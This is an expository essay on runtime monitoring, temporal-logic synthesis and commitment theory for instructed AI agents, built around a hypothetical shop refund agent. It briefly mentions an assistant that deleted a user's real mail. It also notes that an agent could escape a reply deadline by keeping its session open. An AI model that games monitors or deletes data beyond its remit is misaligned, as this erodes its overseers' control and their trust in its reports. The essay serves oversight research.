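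A missed deadline also gives the agent no further reason to act. After step 4, C stays violated whether the agent writes to the customer at step 5 or never. B still requires the reply, so the shop should keep B even though a single, stricter formula could describe every session that satisfies both B and C.

### Instructions that never get a settled verdict

Now suppose the refund service never closes. After any prefix, the run could continue with a reply at every step, which satisfies B, or with a new request and no further replies, which violates B. The three-valued verdict on B is therefore always "?". Bauer and colleagues give an instruction of this form, "every request is eventually acknowledged", as their main reason for moving to four values.

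They call a prefix *ugly* if no finite extension of it would settle the verdict. A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix. For B, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. A and C are monitorable, as is every safety property, because while the verdict is open, some possible event or delay would settle it as violated.

An instruction can be monitorable in only one direction. Over an endless run, a monitor can establish that C has been violated but never that it has been satisfied, because the next request may go unanswered. For "eventually reach the goal", the monitor can establish success but never failure.

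Monitorability guarantees that a settled verdict always remains possible, which is less than a guarantee that one will come. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer and colleagues give a formula that, with events from the shop, could be

((wait ∨ research) U approve) ∨ G wait.

One formula lets the agent wait or do research until an approval comes, or wait forever. From any open prefix, an approval would satisfy the formula, and a payment without approval would violate it, since paying is neither waiting nor research. The formula is therefore monitorable. An agent that waits forever satisfies it and one that does research forever violates it, but the monitor outputs "?" at every step of both runs. Bauer and colleagues use the formula to correct the common belief that monitoring suits only safety properties. It is neither a safety property nor one like "eventually reach the goal",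 where every successful run can be recognized as a success at some definite point.

Four values help with B, because the monitor at least shows when a reply is outstanding. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) objects that they still give very different histories the same verdict. For example, one agent may have answered 500 requests within two steps each and just received another, while a second agent has ignored its only request for 500 steps. In both cases, B counts as violated so far. The paper proposes predicting how a trace will continue from the observations within it, which would distinguish these two agents.

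That seems useful for deciding which session a supervisor should look at first. It is weaker as a judgement of compliance, because it assumes the agent will keep behaving as it has. Summer Yue's assistant had a good record on a small test inbox before it started deleting her real mail.

Another way to get more settled verdicts is to leave out continuations that could never happen in the shop. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) adds a model M of the system and considers only the continuations that M allows:

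Cont_M(σ) = {τ : στ is an infinite run of M}

The verdict on a prefix σ is "true" if every run that extends σ and is possible in the model satisfies the formula, "false" if every such run violates it, and "?" otherwise. Suppose the lookup at step 2 shows that the customer has closed her account and left no address. If the model includes the fact that the shop can't reply without an address, the verdict on B is "false" at step 2, even in a service that never closes. If the model gives the agent no means of paying, the verdict on A is "true" before the first step.

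These verdicts depend on the model being right. If the customer telephones the next day with a new address, the monitor has reported a permanent violation that the agent can still avoid. The definition also fails when the observed prefix is impossible according to M. There are then no continuations, so it is trivially true both that all of them satisfy the formula and that all of them violate it. *Predictive Varanus* avoids this by adding a second check that rejects any prefix that doesn't fit the model.

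### When the session closes

In a session that ends, the last step settles everything. Xiao and colleagues define what happens then for ContrAgent, their system for supervising language-model agents. Each contract, made up of an assumption and a guarantee, has one of three values, with one definition for a running session and another for a closed one:

| Value | While the session runs | When the session has ended |
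|---|---|---|
| IDLE (1) | The prefix permanently violates the assumption | The trace violates the assumption |
| FAIL (0) | The prefix permanently violates the guarantee, but not the assumption | The trace satisfies the assumption and violates the guarantee |
| ACTIVE (e) | Any other case | Any other case |

If B is a guarantee and its assumption is always true, the contract is ACTIVE from the request onwards, because a reply could still come. If the session closes after step 4, the pending obligation becomes a FAIL. If it closes after step 5, the contract ends as ACTIVE, the same value it had while the customer was waiting. The definition has no separate value for a guarantee that the agent has met.

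The values range from FAIL, the lowest, to IDLE, the highest. ContrAgent's verdict on the agent is the lowest value among all contracts, and its verdict on the environment is the highest. One FAIL therefore means that the agent failed the whole session, and one IDLE means that some assumption did not hold.

Xiao and colleagues prove that a live monitor and a replay of the finished trace find the same failures if the complete trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety property. If the trace violates such a guarantee, some prefix already violates it permanently. No prefix can have permanently violated the assumption, because the complete trace satisfies it, so the value at that prefix is FAIL. Conversely, if a prefix permanently violates the guarantee, the complete trace violates it too.

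B doesn't meet the condition on the guarantee, since it can fail only at the close. The condition on the assumption is easier to overlook. Suppose the shop takes C as the guarantee and assumes that the supervisor will decide every request before the session ends. A request arrives, and four steps later there is neither a reply nor a decision. The live monitor reports FAIL, because the deadline has passed and the supervisor might still decide. The session then closes without her decision, so the trace violates the assumption and the replay reports IDLE. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat blame as conditional while an assumption depends on future events. A shop can avoid such reversals by giving the supervisor an earlier deadline than the agent's.

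It therefore matters considerably when a session counts as over. If the shop closes every chat after ten idle minutes, B fails for each customer whose answer took eleven. If the agent decides when to close the session, it can keep B from ever failing by leaving the session open. ContrAgent makes the cut-off somewhat less strict. At the end of a session, it sends the agent a message for each pending guarantee, asking for the missing response, and any guarantee the agent still leaves unmet becomes a FAIL.

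### When the condition never arises

Suppose the owner adds an instruction: "If a refund is over $100, ask me first." In one session, the only refund is $30, and the agent doesn't ask. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the session satisfies the instruction written as an LTL formula. A day without any customers satisfies B for the same reason.

Vranas (2008) argues in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* that commands need a third value here, besides satisfaction and violation. His example is "If you love me, kiss me". You satisfy it if you love the speaker and kiss him, violate it if you love him but don't kiss him, and *avoid* it if you don't love him, whether or not you kiss him. Other philosophers have called an avoided imperative "bypassed", "inapplicable" or "void", and some, including Héctor-Neri Castañeda and Brian Chellas, have rejected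 the third value.

The third value separates instructions that a formula treats as identical. The owner could also have written, "If you haven't asked me, keep the refund to $100 or less." In ordinary logic, this is equivalent to the first version. By Vranas's definition, the two differ in three cases out of four from the formula's verdict or from each other:

| Session | Formula for either version | "If over $100, ask me" | "If you haven't asked, stay within $100" |
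|---|---|---|---|
| $300, agent asked | Satisfied | Satisfied | Avoided |
| $300, agent didn't ask | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| $30, agent asked | Satisfied | Avoided | Avoided |
| $30, agent didn't ask | Satisfied | Avoided | Satisfied |

All three columns mark the same session as a violation, so a monitor that only raises alarms works equally well with the formula. The difference between the columns matters when counting successes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions involve a refund over $100, and the agent fails to ask in 8 of them. The compliance rate is 99.2% if sessions without such a refund count as satisfying the instruction, but 20% among the 10 sessions where the instruction applied.

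Assume-guarantee contracts also have a value for this case, but it applies only if whoever writes the contract makes the condition an assumption. If the assumption is "the refund is over $100", a $30 request violates it and the contract becomes IDLE. If the condition is instead a trigger inside the guarantee, as in G(request → F reply), the contract stays ACTIVE to the end of a session in which the trigger never occurs. The record then doesn't distinguish that session from one in which the agent did what the guarantee required.

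An assumption suits conditions the agent is entitled to rely on, such as a working policy service. In ContrAgent, a failed assumption means that the environment is at fault, and Xiao and colleagues allow the system to suppress incoming messages that violate one. A customer who asks for $30 has done nothing wrong, and the shop would hardly want its software to discard her request. Ordinary conditions like this belong in the guarantee as "if" clauses, and whoever evaluates the agent can count separately how often each condition was met.

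Some instructions have a condition that should never be met, such as "If you have paid without approval, tell the supervisor at once." An agent that obeys A never triggers this instruction. Once the agent breaks A, the verdict on A can no longer change and its monitor has nothing more to report. The shop still cares a great deal about what the agent does next, so the second instruction needs its own monitor. Vranas leaves such second-best instructions, like "don't smoke; but if you do, at least smoke in moderation", out of his theory in that paper.

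During a run, a verdict of "avoided" is provisional, like any other. A $300 request may arrive a minute before closing time, so the monitor can make the verdict final only when the session ends or such a request has become impossible. It may also be unclear whether the condition arose. Kit Fine, in *Compliance and Command III*, distinguishes an objective reading of a conditional command, which depends on the facts, from a subjective one, which depends on what the agent knows. If the shop's records mistakenly list a $300 refund as $30, an agent that pays without asking has violated the owner's instruction on the objective reading and avoided it on the subjective one. Fine observes that the two readings coincide if the agent always knows the relevant circumstances, and that otherwise a command is of little use as a guide.

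Fine's own theory evaluates conditional commands using plans, which assign an action to each circumstance. A plan to take an umbrella when it rains complies with "take an umbrella if it rains", even if it doesn't rain. In the shop example, the theory distinguishes between two agents that have so far handled only small refunds, where one would ask the owner about a $300 refund and the other would just pay it. Every monitor described here gives both agents the same verdict because their traces are the same.

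## Whether the agent can still bring compliance about

When a monitor reports that an instruction is still open, at least one compliant continuation remains. The agent may be unable to bring it about, because other people's choices also decide what happens next. Suppose the shop tells the agent to pay one particular refund and keeps A in force. Together, the two instructions require

F pay ∧ (¬pay W approve).

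A session with a request, an approval and then a payment satisfies this formula, so compliance is still possible when the request arrives. But if the supervisor refuses, the agent can only leave the refund unpaid or pay it without approval, and the formula is false either way.

Computer scientists analyse this as a game between the agent and its environment, which here includes the supervisor, the owner and the payment service. The agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula. An instruction is *realizable* if the agent has a *winning strategy*, meaning one that wins whatever the environment does. Computing such a strategy from the formula is called *synthesis*. The supervisor counts as an opponent even if she isn't hostile, because a guarantee has to hold whatever she decides.

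### Working backwards from success

Suppose the agent can appeal to the owner if the supervisor refuses:

```
start ---ask---> supervisor ---approves---> approved ---pay---> paid
  |                  |                         ^
 pay              refuses                   approves
  |                  |                         |
  v                  v                         |
broken <---pay--- refused ------appeal-----> owner ---refuses---> closed
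```

The supervisor and the owner choose at the positions named after them, and the agent chooses at the others. The agent may also stop whenever it is its turn to choose. At "closed", approval is no longer possible.

One finds the winning positions, those from which the agent has a winning strategy, by working backwards from "paid". Starting with "paid" in the set, one adds every position where the agent has at least one move into the set, and every position where every possible decision by the supervisor or owner leads into it. One repeats this until there are no more positions to add.

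"Approved" joins the set because the agent can pay from there. The supervisor's position stays out because she might refuse, and the owner's position also stays out. No other position qualifies, so the agent can guarantee success only after somebody has approved.

Now suppose the owner has promised to grant every appeal, which removes the arrow to "closed". The set grows further:

| Round | Position added | Reason |
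|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | The agent can pay |
| 2 | Owner | The only possible answer is approval |
| 3 | Refused | The agent can appeal |
| 4 | Supervisor | Both answers lead to winning positions |
| 5 | Start | The agent can ask |

The table also contains the winning strategy. At each of its positions, the agent makes the move that caused the position to be added to the set. Every move then leads to a position added in an earlier round, so the refund goes out after at most five moves.

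The result depends heavily on which arrows the drawing includes. If the supervisor can put the request aside indefinitely, her position has an arrow back to itself and never joins the set. If the payment service can fail permanently, even "approved" drops out. Because delays and failures like these are possible, few tasks in a real shop come with a strict guarantee.

Taken alone, A is realizable from the start because the agent can choose never to pay. When an instruction prohibits something, one works backwards from the violation and collects the positions from which the environment can force it. The agent has to stay outside that set.

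*Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, defines a strategy as winning if every run it can produce has some finite prefix that satisfies the formula. This definition suits tasks that end, but standing instructions such as A need care. A single step without a payment satisfies A, so an agent would achieve A at once, and the definition would not limit what it did next. The definition works as intended for the combined formula above, because the same prefix has to contain the payment and respect A.

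### What synthesis costs

LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, and no algorithm can avoid this. The growth is roughly 2^(2ⁿ), which is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) credits the lower bound to Pnueli and Rosner. LTLf synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, a result that *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) attributes to De Giacomo and Vardi.

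The backward search takes little computation for a given graph because it examines each arrow only about once, but the graph can have a very large number of positions. Each position combines a state of the shop with a state of the formula's automaton, and that automaton can be doubly exponential in size. Every yes-or-no fact about the shop also doubles the number of its possible states, so 20 facts give about a million. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore measure the complexity of LTLf synthesis separately for the goal, in which it is 2EXPTIME-complete, and for the number of facts, in which it is EXPTIME-complete.

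LTLf is usually easier in practice because automata for finite traces are simple to make deterministic, a step that is a well-known bottleneck for infinite traces. The automata for A, B and C have only two to five states, so the harder job for instructions like these is probably listing everything that customers, supervisors and payment services might do.

### Giving up control of the outcome

An agent can lose the ability to guarantee compliance through its own choice, before it violates anything. Suppose that at step 2 the refund agent hands the case to the supervisor, who will write to the customer when she has time. She may well write by step 4, so a monitor for C still reports an open verdict. But the agent could have written to the customer itself, and now compliance depends on the supervisor.

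Aminof and colleagues show how such a move can be detected by a manager who assigns tasks to several agents and, like a monitor, has only the trace to go on. For each agent, a *guardrail automaton* flags a history if no strategy that enforces the instruction could have produced it. The first time it flags a history, the agent's last move is at fault, because at least one such strategy could have produced the history before that move.

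The refund agent fails C at step 2 on this test, even if the supervisor then replies in time and the trace satisfies C. Whether the shop wants that alarm depends on whether it asked for a prompt reply or for an agent that ensures one. If the instruction is to do something eventually, the guardrail automaton raises no alarm as long as the agent can still do it at the next step. A monitor for B likewise raises no alarm in a service that never closes.

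When no strategy enforces the instruction, the automaton flags the agent before it has done anything. This happens with "pay the refund, never without approval" as long as the supervisor and the owner are both free to refuse. The manager can then add an assumption about the others:

Enforce_agent(φ, Enforce_supervisor(ψ))

This stands for all the agent's strategies that ensure φ, provided the supervisor uses some strategy that ensures ψ. If ψ is "approve every refund request", the agent can ensure the payment by requesting a refund. The assumptions can be nested, so the supervisor's promise may depend on what she expects of the agent. Nesting them does not change the problem's complexity class.

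An instruction rules out nothing if it assumes something the others can't ensure. Suppose the manager writes "the customer gets paid" for ψ. Only the agent makes payments, so the supervisor can't ensure this, and none of her strategies fits the assumption. By the definition, every strategy of the agent then counts as compliant, including paying at once without approval. The manager should first check that the others can ensure ψ.

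### Doing one's best without a guarantee

When the supervisor may refuse, a program that only looks for winning strategies reports "unrealizable" and gives the agent nothing to do, even though a sensible employee would still ask her. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) describes strategies for this situation, under which the agent does nothing that would needlessly prevent it from reaching its goal.

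The definition compares strategies case by case. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment against which the other succeeds. It *strictly* dominates the other if it also succeeds in at least one further case. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strictly dominates it. For the refund with a possible appeal, the comparison looks like this:

| Strategy | Supervisor approves | Only the owner would approve | Neither would approve |
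|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Pay at once | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ask, stop if refused | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Ask, appeal if refused | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Only the last of these strategies is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so an agent that uses one loses no guarantee it could have had. A best-effort strategy always exists, and finding one is again 2EXPTIME-complete.

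A history has the value "win" if the agent can guarantee success from there, "pending" if it can't but some continuation succeeds, and "lose" if none does. A best-effort strategy can equivalently be defined as one that achieves the highest available value at every history it can reach. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that such a strategy adapts by enforcing a goal if the environment's cooperation makes it enforceable. In the drawing, "refused" is pending, so the agent has to appeal, and "approved" is winning, so it has to pay.

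Whether a strategy is best-effort doesn't depend on probabilities. Suppose there are two supervisors and the agent has time to ask only one. Asking either is best-effort, because each might approve when the other would refuse. This holds even if one supervisor approves 90% of requests and the other approves 1%. Neither choice meets the stricter standard of a *dominant* strategy, which dominates all others.

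A worse problem appears once the goal can no longer be achieved. At "closed", every strategy has the value "lose", so a best-effort strategy may do anything, including pay without approval. The combined formula is already certain to fail, and it cannot express that breaking A would make matters worse.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives separate instead of joining them into one formula, and tries to achieve as many as possible. Its *max-guarantee* synthesis commits in advance to a maximal set of objectives that the agent can guarantee. For the refund agent, this could be A alone, since the agent can refrain from paying, or the payment alone, since it can pay at once. *Max-observation* synthesis aims for the largest set actually achieved in each run, which favours asking and appealing. An incremental version commits to more objectives when an opportunity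 arises, for example when the supervisor's approval lets the agent guarantee both.

But if both people refuse, the agent can again have only A or the payment, and counting objectives doesn't determine which it should choose. The shop has to say that A comes first.

### A new instruction for a busy agent

Gutierrez and colleagues build such a ranking into the agent. Its tasks and background safety requirements are both LTL formulas, and no instruction can change or override the safety requirements. Each action has a cost, and the agent has a limited budget. They mainly ask what an instruction means when the agent already has other things to do, and they define a range of readings. These run from a cautious one, in which the agent should try the new task only if everything else can remain unchanged, to "drop everything and get this done".

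For each reading, the paper gives a precondition, which must hold beforehand, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. A constructed example shows why such conditions are useful, though its four readings are illustrations, not the paper's definitions. The refund agent has a budget of 10. Its old task, clearing a backlog of requests, takes 7, and a new one, a report on returns, takes 4, so doing them separately would take 11. In one case, a joint plan takes 9 because both tasks use the same lookups. In another, it takes 12 because each refund changes the figures and the agent has to count again.

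| Reading | Precondition | Postcondition | Joint plan costs 9 | Joint plan costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plan | The new task fits beside the old plan as it stands | The agent follows the old plan and also does the new task | Declines | Declines |
| Keep the old task | Some strategy achieves both | The agent achieves both | Does both | Declines |
| Give way if necessary | Some strategy achieves the new task | The agent achieves the new task, and the old one if both fit | Does both | New task only |
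| Drop everything | Some strategy achieves the new task | The agent achieves the new task | New task only | New task only |

Every strategy in the table has to stay within the budget and respect the safety requirements, so "Drop everything" doesn't permit a payment without approval if A is one of those requirements. If the precondition fails, the agent carries on as before.

The cautious readings differ only when the joint plan requires 9. "Everything else unchanged" could mean that the agent keeps its plan as it is or that it still completes the old task, and an owner who says "if you can fit it in" probably means the latter. "Drop everything" also sacrifices more than it appears to, because finishing the report on its own leaves the agent with 6, which is too little for the backlog, although a joint plan would have covered both.

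The timing of the request also matters. If the agent has already spent 7 on the backlog when the owner asks for the report, it has 3 left, so even the precondition for "drop everything" is not met.

These four preconditions are hard to check in general. Even with no old task, no safety requirements and an ample budget, checking any one of them means deciding whether the agent can ensure that an LTL formula holds whatever the environment does. This is LTL synthesis, so the general check is at least as hard.

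### Which tasks to keep

An agent may already have several tasks when a new one arrives. If it can't guarantee them all together, it could look for the largest set that it can. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) notes that this may require solving a separate synthesis problem for each of exponentially many combinations; ten tasks, for example, have 1,024 subsets. As a simpler alternative, the paper suggests ranking the tasks and keeping the highest-ranked ones that can be guaranteed together.

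De Giacomo and colleagues turn this into a precise procedure. Their system keeps a list of goals in order of priority and a strategy that guarantees all of them. Suppose the refund agent's list is:

1. today's refunds
2. the backlog
3. the report
4. the returns page

The owner now wants the agent to warn buyers about a faulty kettle and ranks this goal second. If the agent can't guarantee both today's refunds and the warning, the system rejects the new goal and changes nothing. Otherwise, the system adds the warning and goes down the rest of the list, keeping each goal that the agent can still guarantee along with those already kept. It might keep the backlog, drop the report, and keep the returns page.

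If the system's model of the shop tracked the money left, two of the readings above would be choices about which task takes priority. Ranking the new task last protects the old one, while ranking it first lets the system drop the old one if necessary. But with a fixed ranking, one demanding task near the top can rule out many lower ones that could all have been done together.

When the system adds a goal, it checks whether the new strategy is winning given the history since the agent adopted each goal. A strategy that started from scratch would repeat order lookups the agent had already made. A second version of the system stores only what remains of each formula after progression, so it doesn't need to keep any histories.

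Counting only events from the moment an instruction is adopted can make an agent seek approval it already has. Suppose the supervisor approves a refund in the morning and the shop gives the agent instruction A at noon, before the agent has paid. If the trace records the approval as a single event, it doesn't count, and the agent has to ask again.

The system also accepts only goals it can guarantee. It would reject "pay the refund, never without approval" for the same reason that the goal is unrealizable in synthesis. The approach gives strong assurance for the goals it accepts, but a shop would also want an agent that does its best on work with an uncertain outcome.

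### Holding on to a goal or letting it go

An older line of research studies how firmly an agent should hold on to a goal when success isn't guaranteed. Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* describes how such an agent picks a plan for each top-level goal and starts executing the steps. If a step is a subgoal, the agent picks a further plan for it. The chosen plans make up the agent's intentions. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* notes that the mainstream ways of programming these agents don't ensure that their goals remain jointly achievable, so the agent needs a rule for when to drop one.

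In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined a *persistent goal*. The agent believes the goal is not yet true, wants it to become true, and gives it up only when it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be. In a weaker version, the goal also depends on a reason, and the agent may drop the goal if it stops believing that the reason holds. For an instructed agent, the natural reason is that the person who instructed it still wants the result.

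Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three degrees of commitment. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A blindly committed refund agent would keep asking for approval even after the owner has turned down the appeal. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer believes that any continuation achieves the goal. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention as long as the result is still one of its goals.

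The single-minded agent requires only that some continuation succeed, while De Giacomo and colleagues require a strategy that succeeds whatever happens. So after the supervisor refuses, the single-minded agent still appeals, as a best-effort strategy would, and stops only when the case is closed. But the test depends on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly concludes that the owner never grants appeals drops the refund without violating its commitment as defined.

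In some systems the agent changes its goals on its own. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) presents an architecture in which agents derive new goals from higher-level objectives, and tests it on simulated vehicles that switch goals during search-and-rescue and survey missions. This makes sense when conditions change faster than anyone can give orders. In the case of the refund agent, the shop would probably want to choose which tasks to drop, or at least be told when the agent drops one. In the design by De Giacomo and colleagues, a separate component decides when to add or drop goals, mostly in response to other agents.

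An agent that drops a task halfway can leave work that still needs to be done. Some agent languages let the programmer attach an abort routine to a plan, to clean up if the agent abandons the plan. The refund agent needs such a routine for when it has paid a customer but not yet written to her. If the owner says "drop everything" at that moment and the agent obeys literally, the customer has her money but no explanation, and B is still waiting for a reply.

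## Judging a present act by what the agent would do later

Suppose the refund agent can claim a difficult case, which signals the shop's staff to leave it alone. If the agent claims the case and finishes it, the customer gets a quick answer. If it claims the case and neglects it, she gets no answer. If it doesn't claim the case, an employee handles it more slowly. The agent can finish any case it claims, so it has a winning strategy, but its record shows that it usually neglects cases like this one. Should it claim the case?

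Claiming the case is the right first step only if the agent then finishes it. The agent could finish it but wouldn't. Moral philosophers have discussed such choices since the 1970s, mostly with people in mind.

### Professor Procrastinate

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, discuss the standard example, a variant of a case that Holly Goldman published in 1978. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. Nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. With some constructed values, his situation looks like this:

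| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, and someone less suitable writes it | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

*Actualists* judge an act by what would in fact happen if he did it. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so he should decline. *Possibilists* hold that he should do whatever belongs to the best course of action he could follow over the rest of his life. That course is to accept and then write, so he should accept.

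The two sides can agree about what the professor is able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) distinguishes two senses of ability. In one sense he can accept and write, because he can accept now and, once he has accepted, he can write. In a stricter sense he can do both only if wanting to now would be enough to make him write later, which it wouldn't. The two sides disagree about which courses of action count as his options when we decide what he ought to do.

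### The case for each side

The actualist answer is attractive because it avoids a foreseeable bad result. Christopher Woodard gives a case where only the person's own interests are at stake. Smith would enjoy a trip, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It seems foolish for her to buy one, even though she could board. Likewise, a friend who knows the professor well would advise him to decline.

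Possibilists can accept the point about advice. They reply that an adviser also ought to do the best she can, and that this sometimes means recommending something the other person ought not to do. In Fred Feldman's example, a child always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

One argument for possibilism is that it preserves a simple inference. If the professor ought to accept and write, it seems to follow that he ought to accept. Another is that it doesn't let him escape a duty by being unreliable. The main objection to actualism is that it does. In an extreme case, a murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow, but if he spares today's victim, he will freely kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills today, he will stop there. Actualists have to conclude that he ought to kill today, although he could easily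 kill nobody.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst result. The professor who accepts because he ought to accept and write, but then doesn't write, ends up with 0, and the objection gets stronger as the harm of an unwritten review grows. Possibilists answer by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. His unconditional obligation is to accept and write. Given that he won't write, he also has a conditional obligation to decline. This distinction removes much of the objection's force, but the professor still has to know which obligation to act on when he replies to the editor.

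Possibilism can also excuse bad character. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Andy, who could donate to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading about ethics, but would donate only if he read. Possibilists allow him to play, because playing and then donating would be as good as reading and then donating.

### Views in between

Jackson and Pargetter accept both verdicts. If the options are accepting and declining, the professor ought to decline. If they are whole courses of action, he ought to accept and write. He can't both decline and accept, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their argument that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write after accepting, and that would no longer be true if he did accept and write. On this view he ought to accept and write but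 ought not to accept, so the simple inference from "he ought to accept and write" to "he ought to accept" fails. The view also doesn't give him a single answer for the editor.

Douglas Portmore's *securitism* limits a person's options to what they can secure now, roughly by forming the right intentions and having attitudes they are permitted to have. Whether the professor should accept therefore depends on why he wouldn't write the review. If he would put it off whatever he resolved today, he can't secure writing it, and he should decline. But if he would fail only because he plans, when he accepts, never to write it, and he could secure the review by deciding today to write it, he ought to accept and write. Securitism thus doesn't let him use his present bad intentions as an excuse, but critics object that it still excuses future weakness. Securitists reply that we should treat our own later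 acts, where we can't control them now, like the acts of other people.

This reply leads to a problem that Jacob Ross raised. Suppose the best Sally can secure today is that she will kill only one person in five years, although when the day comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. On Portmore's view, she ought today to kill one person on that day, but when the day comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross amends the view so that what she ought to do on that day depends on what she will control by then.

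A hybrid view uses two senses of "ought", one for possibilist judgements and one for actualist or securitist ones. Michael McKinsey similarly ranks obligations, so that the professor's primary obligation is to accept and write, and his secondary obligation, if he won't do that, is to decline.

I find the hybrid view most useful for an instructed agent because the shop has two decisions to make. The shop should consider what the agent would do with difficult cases when deciding whether to let the agent claim them. If the agent neglects a case, the shop must also decide whether the agent is at fault, and there it matters that the agent could have finished the case.

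### When the later act is uncertain

The original story stipulates that the professor won't write. If he would write with probability p after accepting, we can compare the expected values of his two choices. Accepting is better if

10p + 0(1 − p) > 5,

that is, if p is greater than one half. More generally, let b be the value of taking both steps, d the value of declining and z the value of taking only the first step. Accepting is better if

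p > (d − z) / (b − z).

The required probability therefore depends on the stakes. In *Probabilism*, Yishai Cohen and Travis Timmerman discuss a doctor, Stella, whose patient needs two injections. In one version, the first injection alone kills him, but without treatment he stays ill. With illustrative values of 10 for the cure, 5 for no treatment and −1,000 for the first injection alone, she should begin only if the chance that she will continue exceeds about 99.5%. In another version, he will die tomorrow unless he is cured, so a fatal first injection would shorten his life by a day. If the cure is worth 1,000, no treatment 1 and the first injection alone 0, a chance above 0.1% is enough.

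Cohen and Timmerman argue that this explains why actualism seems right in the first version and possibilism in the second. They define an agent's obligation by expected value, using the objective probability of the later act. They hold that if there is no chance Stella will give the second injection, she can't give it, so the theory doesn't excuse her from anything she could do.

I don't think this fully answers the worry about excuses. Suppose the professor's bad habits reduce his chance of writing the review from 0.6 to 0.4. He could still write it, but he is no longer obliged to accept.

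### Predicting one's own choice

To use the formula, the professor needs an estimate of his own future behaviour. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a person should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between, a view Levi expressed as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of the arguments uses bets. Suppose a colleague offers the professor a ticket that pays $10 if he accepts the editor's invitation, and the professor has no strong preference either way. He would happily pay $9 for it, because he could then accept and collect. He would also pay $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if he declines. The prices reflect his control over the outcome. If they measured his beliefs, he would think each option at least 90% likely, which is impossible. Levi also argued that someone who is already certain not to take an option can't seriously deliberate about taking it.

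Critics such as James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek answer that the bets show only that betting is a poor way to measure such beliefs. Offering the professor the ticket changes what he has reason to do, so his price for it doesn't reveal what he believed beforehand. He may have accepted nineteen of the last twenty invitations, and it would be odd if deliberating stopped him from learning anything from that.

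Still, self-prediction can make a decision unstable. *Rational procrastination*, another blog post, describes the professor with an overdue phone call. He would rather play a computer game now and call this afternoon. If he expects to call this afternoon, he should play now, but if he expects that he would otherwise never call, he should call now. As he reaches for the phone, he notices that someone ready to call now would probably also call this afternoon, so he might as well play. But once he is inclined to play, he no longer has reason to expect that he will call this afternoon, so he should call now.

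The post compares two theories of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, only the effects of the present choice count, and the post concludes that this theory gives no recommendation here. Under *evidential decision theory*, what a choice indicates about the chooser also counts, so the choice is in effect between always being productive and never being productive, and the theory recommends calling now.

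The restriction Levi and Spohn proposed applies only to the choice an agent is making now. If the professor answers the editor on Monday and would do the writing on Friday, he can forecast on Monday whether he will write. But on Friday he faces a new choice, and Monday's forecast gives him no reason not to write.

An outside observer doesn't have this difficulty. If the supervisor bets that the agent will neglect a case, that gives the agent no reason to neglect it, at least if it doesn't know about the bet. She isn't making the agent's choice, so she can estimate p from its record. If it finished 28 of the last 40 difficult cases it claimed, she has reason to put p at about 0.7. Her estimate becomes harder to use only if she tells the agent, which may then behave differently.

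### Is it already true that the agent will comply?

Actualists usually assume that there is a fact about what the agent will do, and they treat "if he accepted, he would not write" as simply true. A probability estimate of 0.7 doesn't require such a fact.

Logicians represent an open future as a tree. Each point at which something can happen is a *moment*, and each complete path through the tree is a *history*:

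```
                    +--- writes ---------- h1 (10)
      +-- accepts --+
      |             +--- never writes ---- h2 (0)
Monday|
      +-- declines ----------------------- h3 (5)
```

Suppose the professor has just accepted. "He will write" is true on h1 and false on h2, and both histories are still possible. In 1970 Richmond Thomason proposed using *supervaluations* for such sentences. A sentence is true at a moment if it is true on every history through it, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Bauer and colleagues apply much the same test to the continuations of a prefix to get their three-valued verdicts.

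On this account "he will write" is neither true nor false, but "he will write or he won't" is true, because it holds on both histories. If he does write on Friday, it becomes true that on Monday he was going to write. So a prediction can turn out to be correct even though it wasn't true when somebody made it.

Cohen and Timmerman instead count both predictions as false beforehand. They reason that a free act settles a question, which it could not do if the answer were already fixed. They take "he will write" to mean either that he writes the review in every possible future or that there is a single actual future in which he does, and both claims are false while the matter is open. A third view is that one possible future is already the actual one, although nobody knows which.

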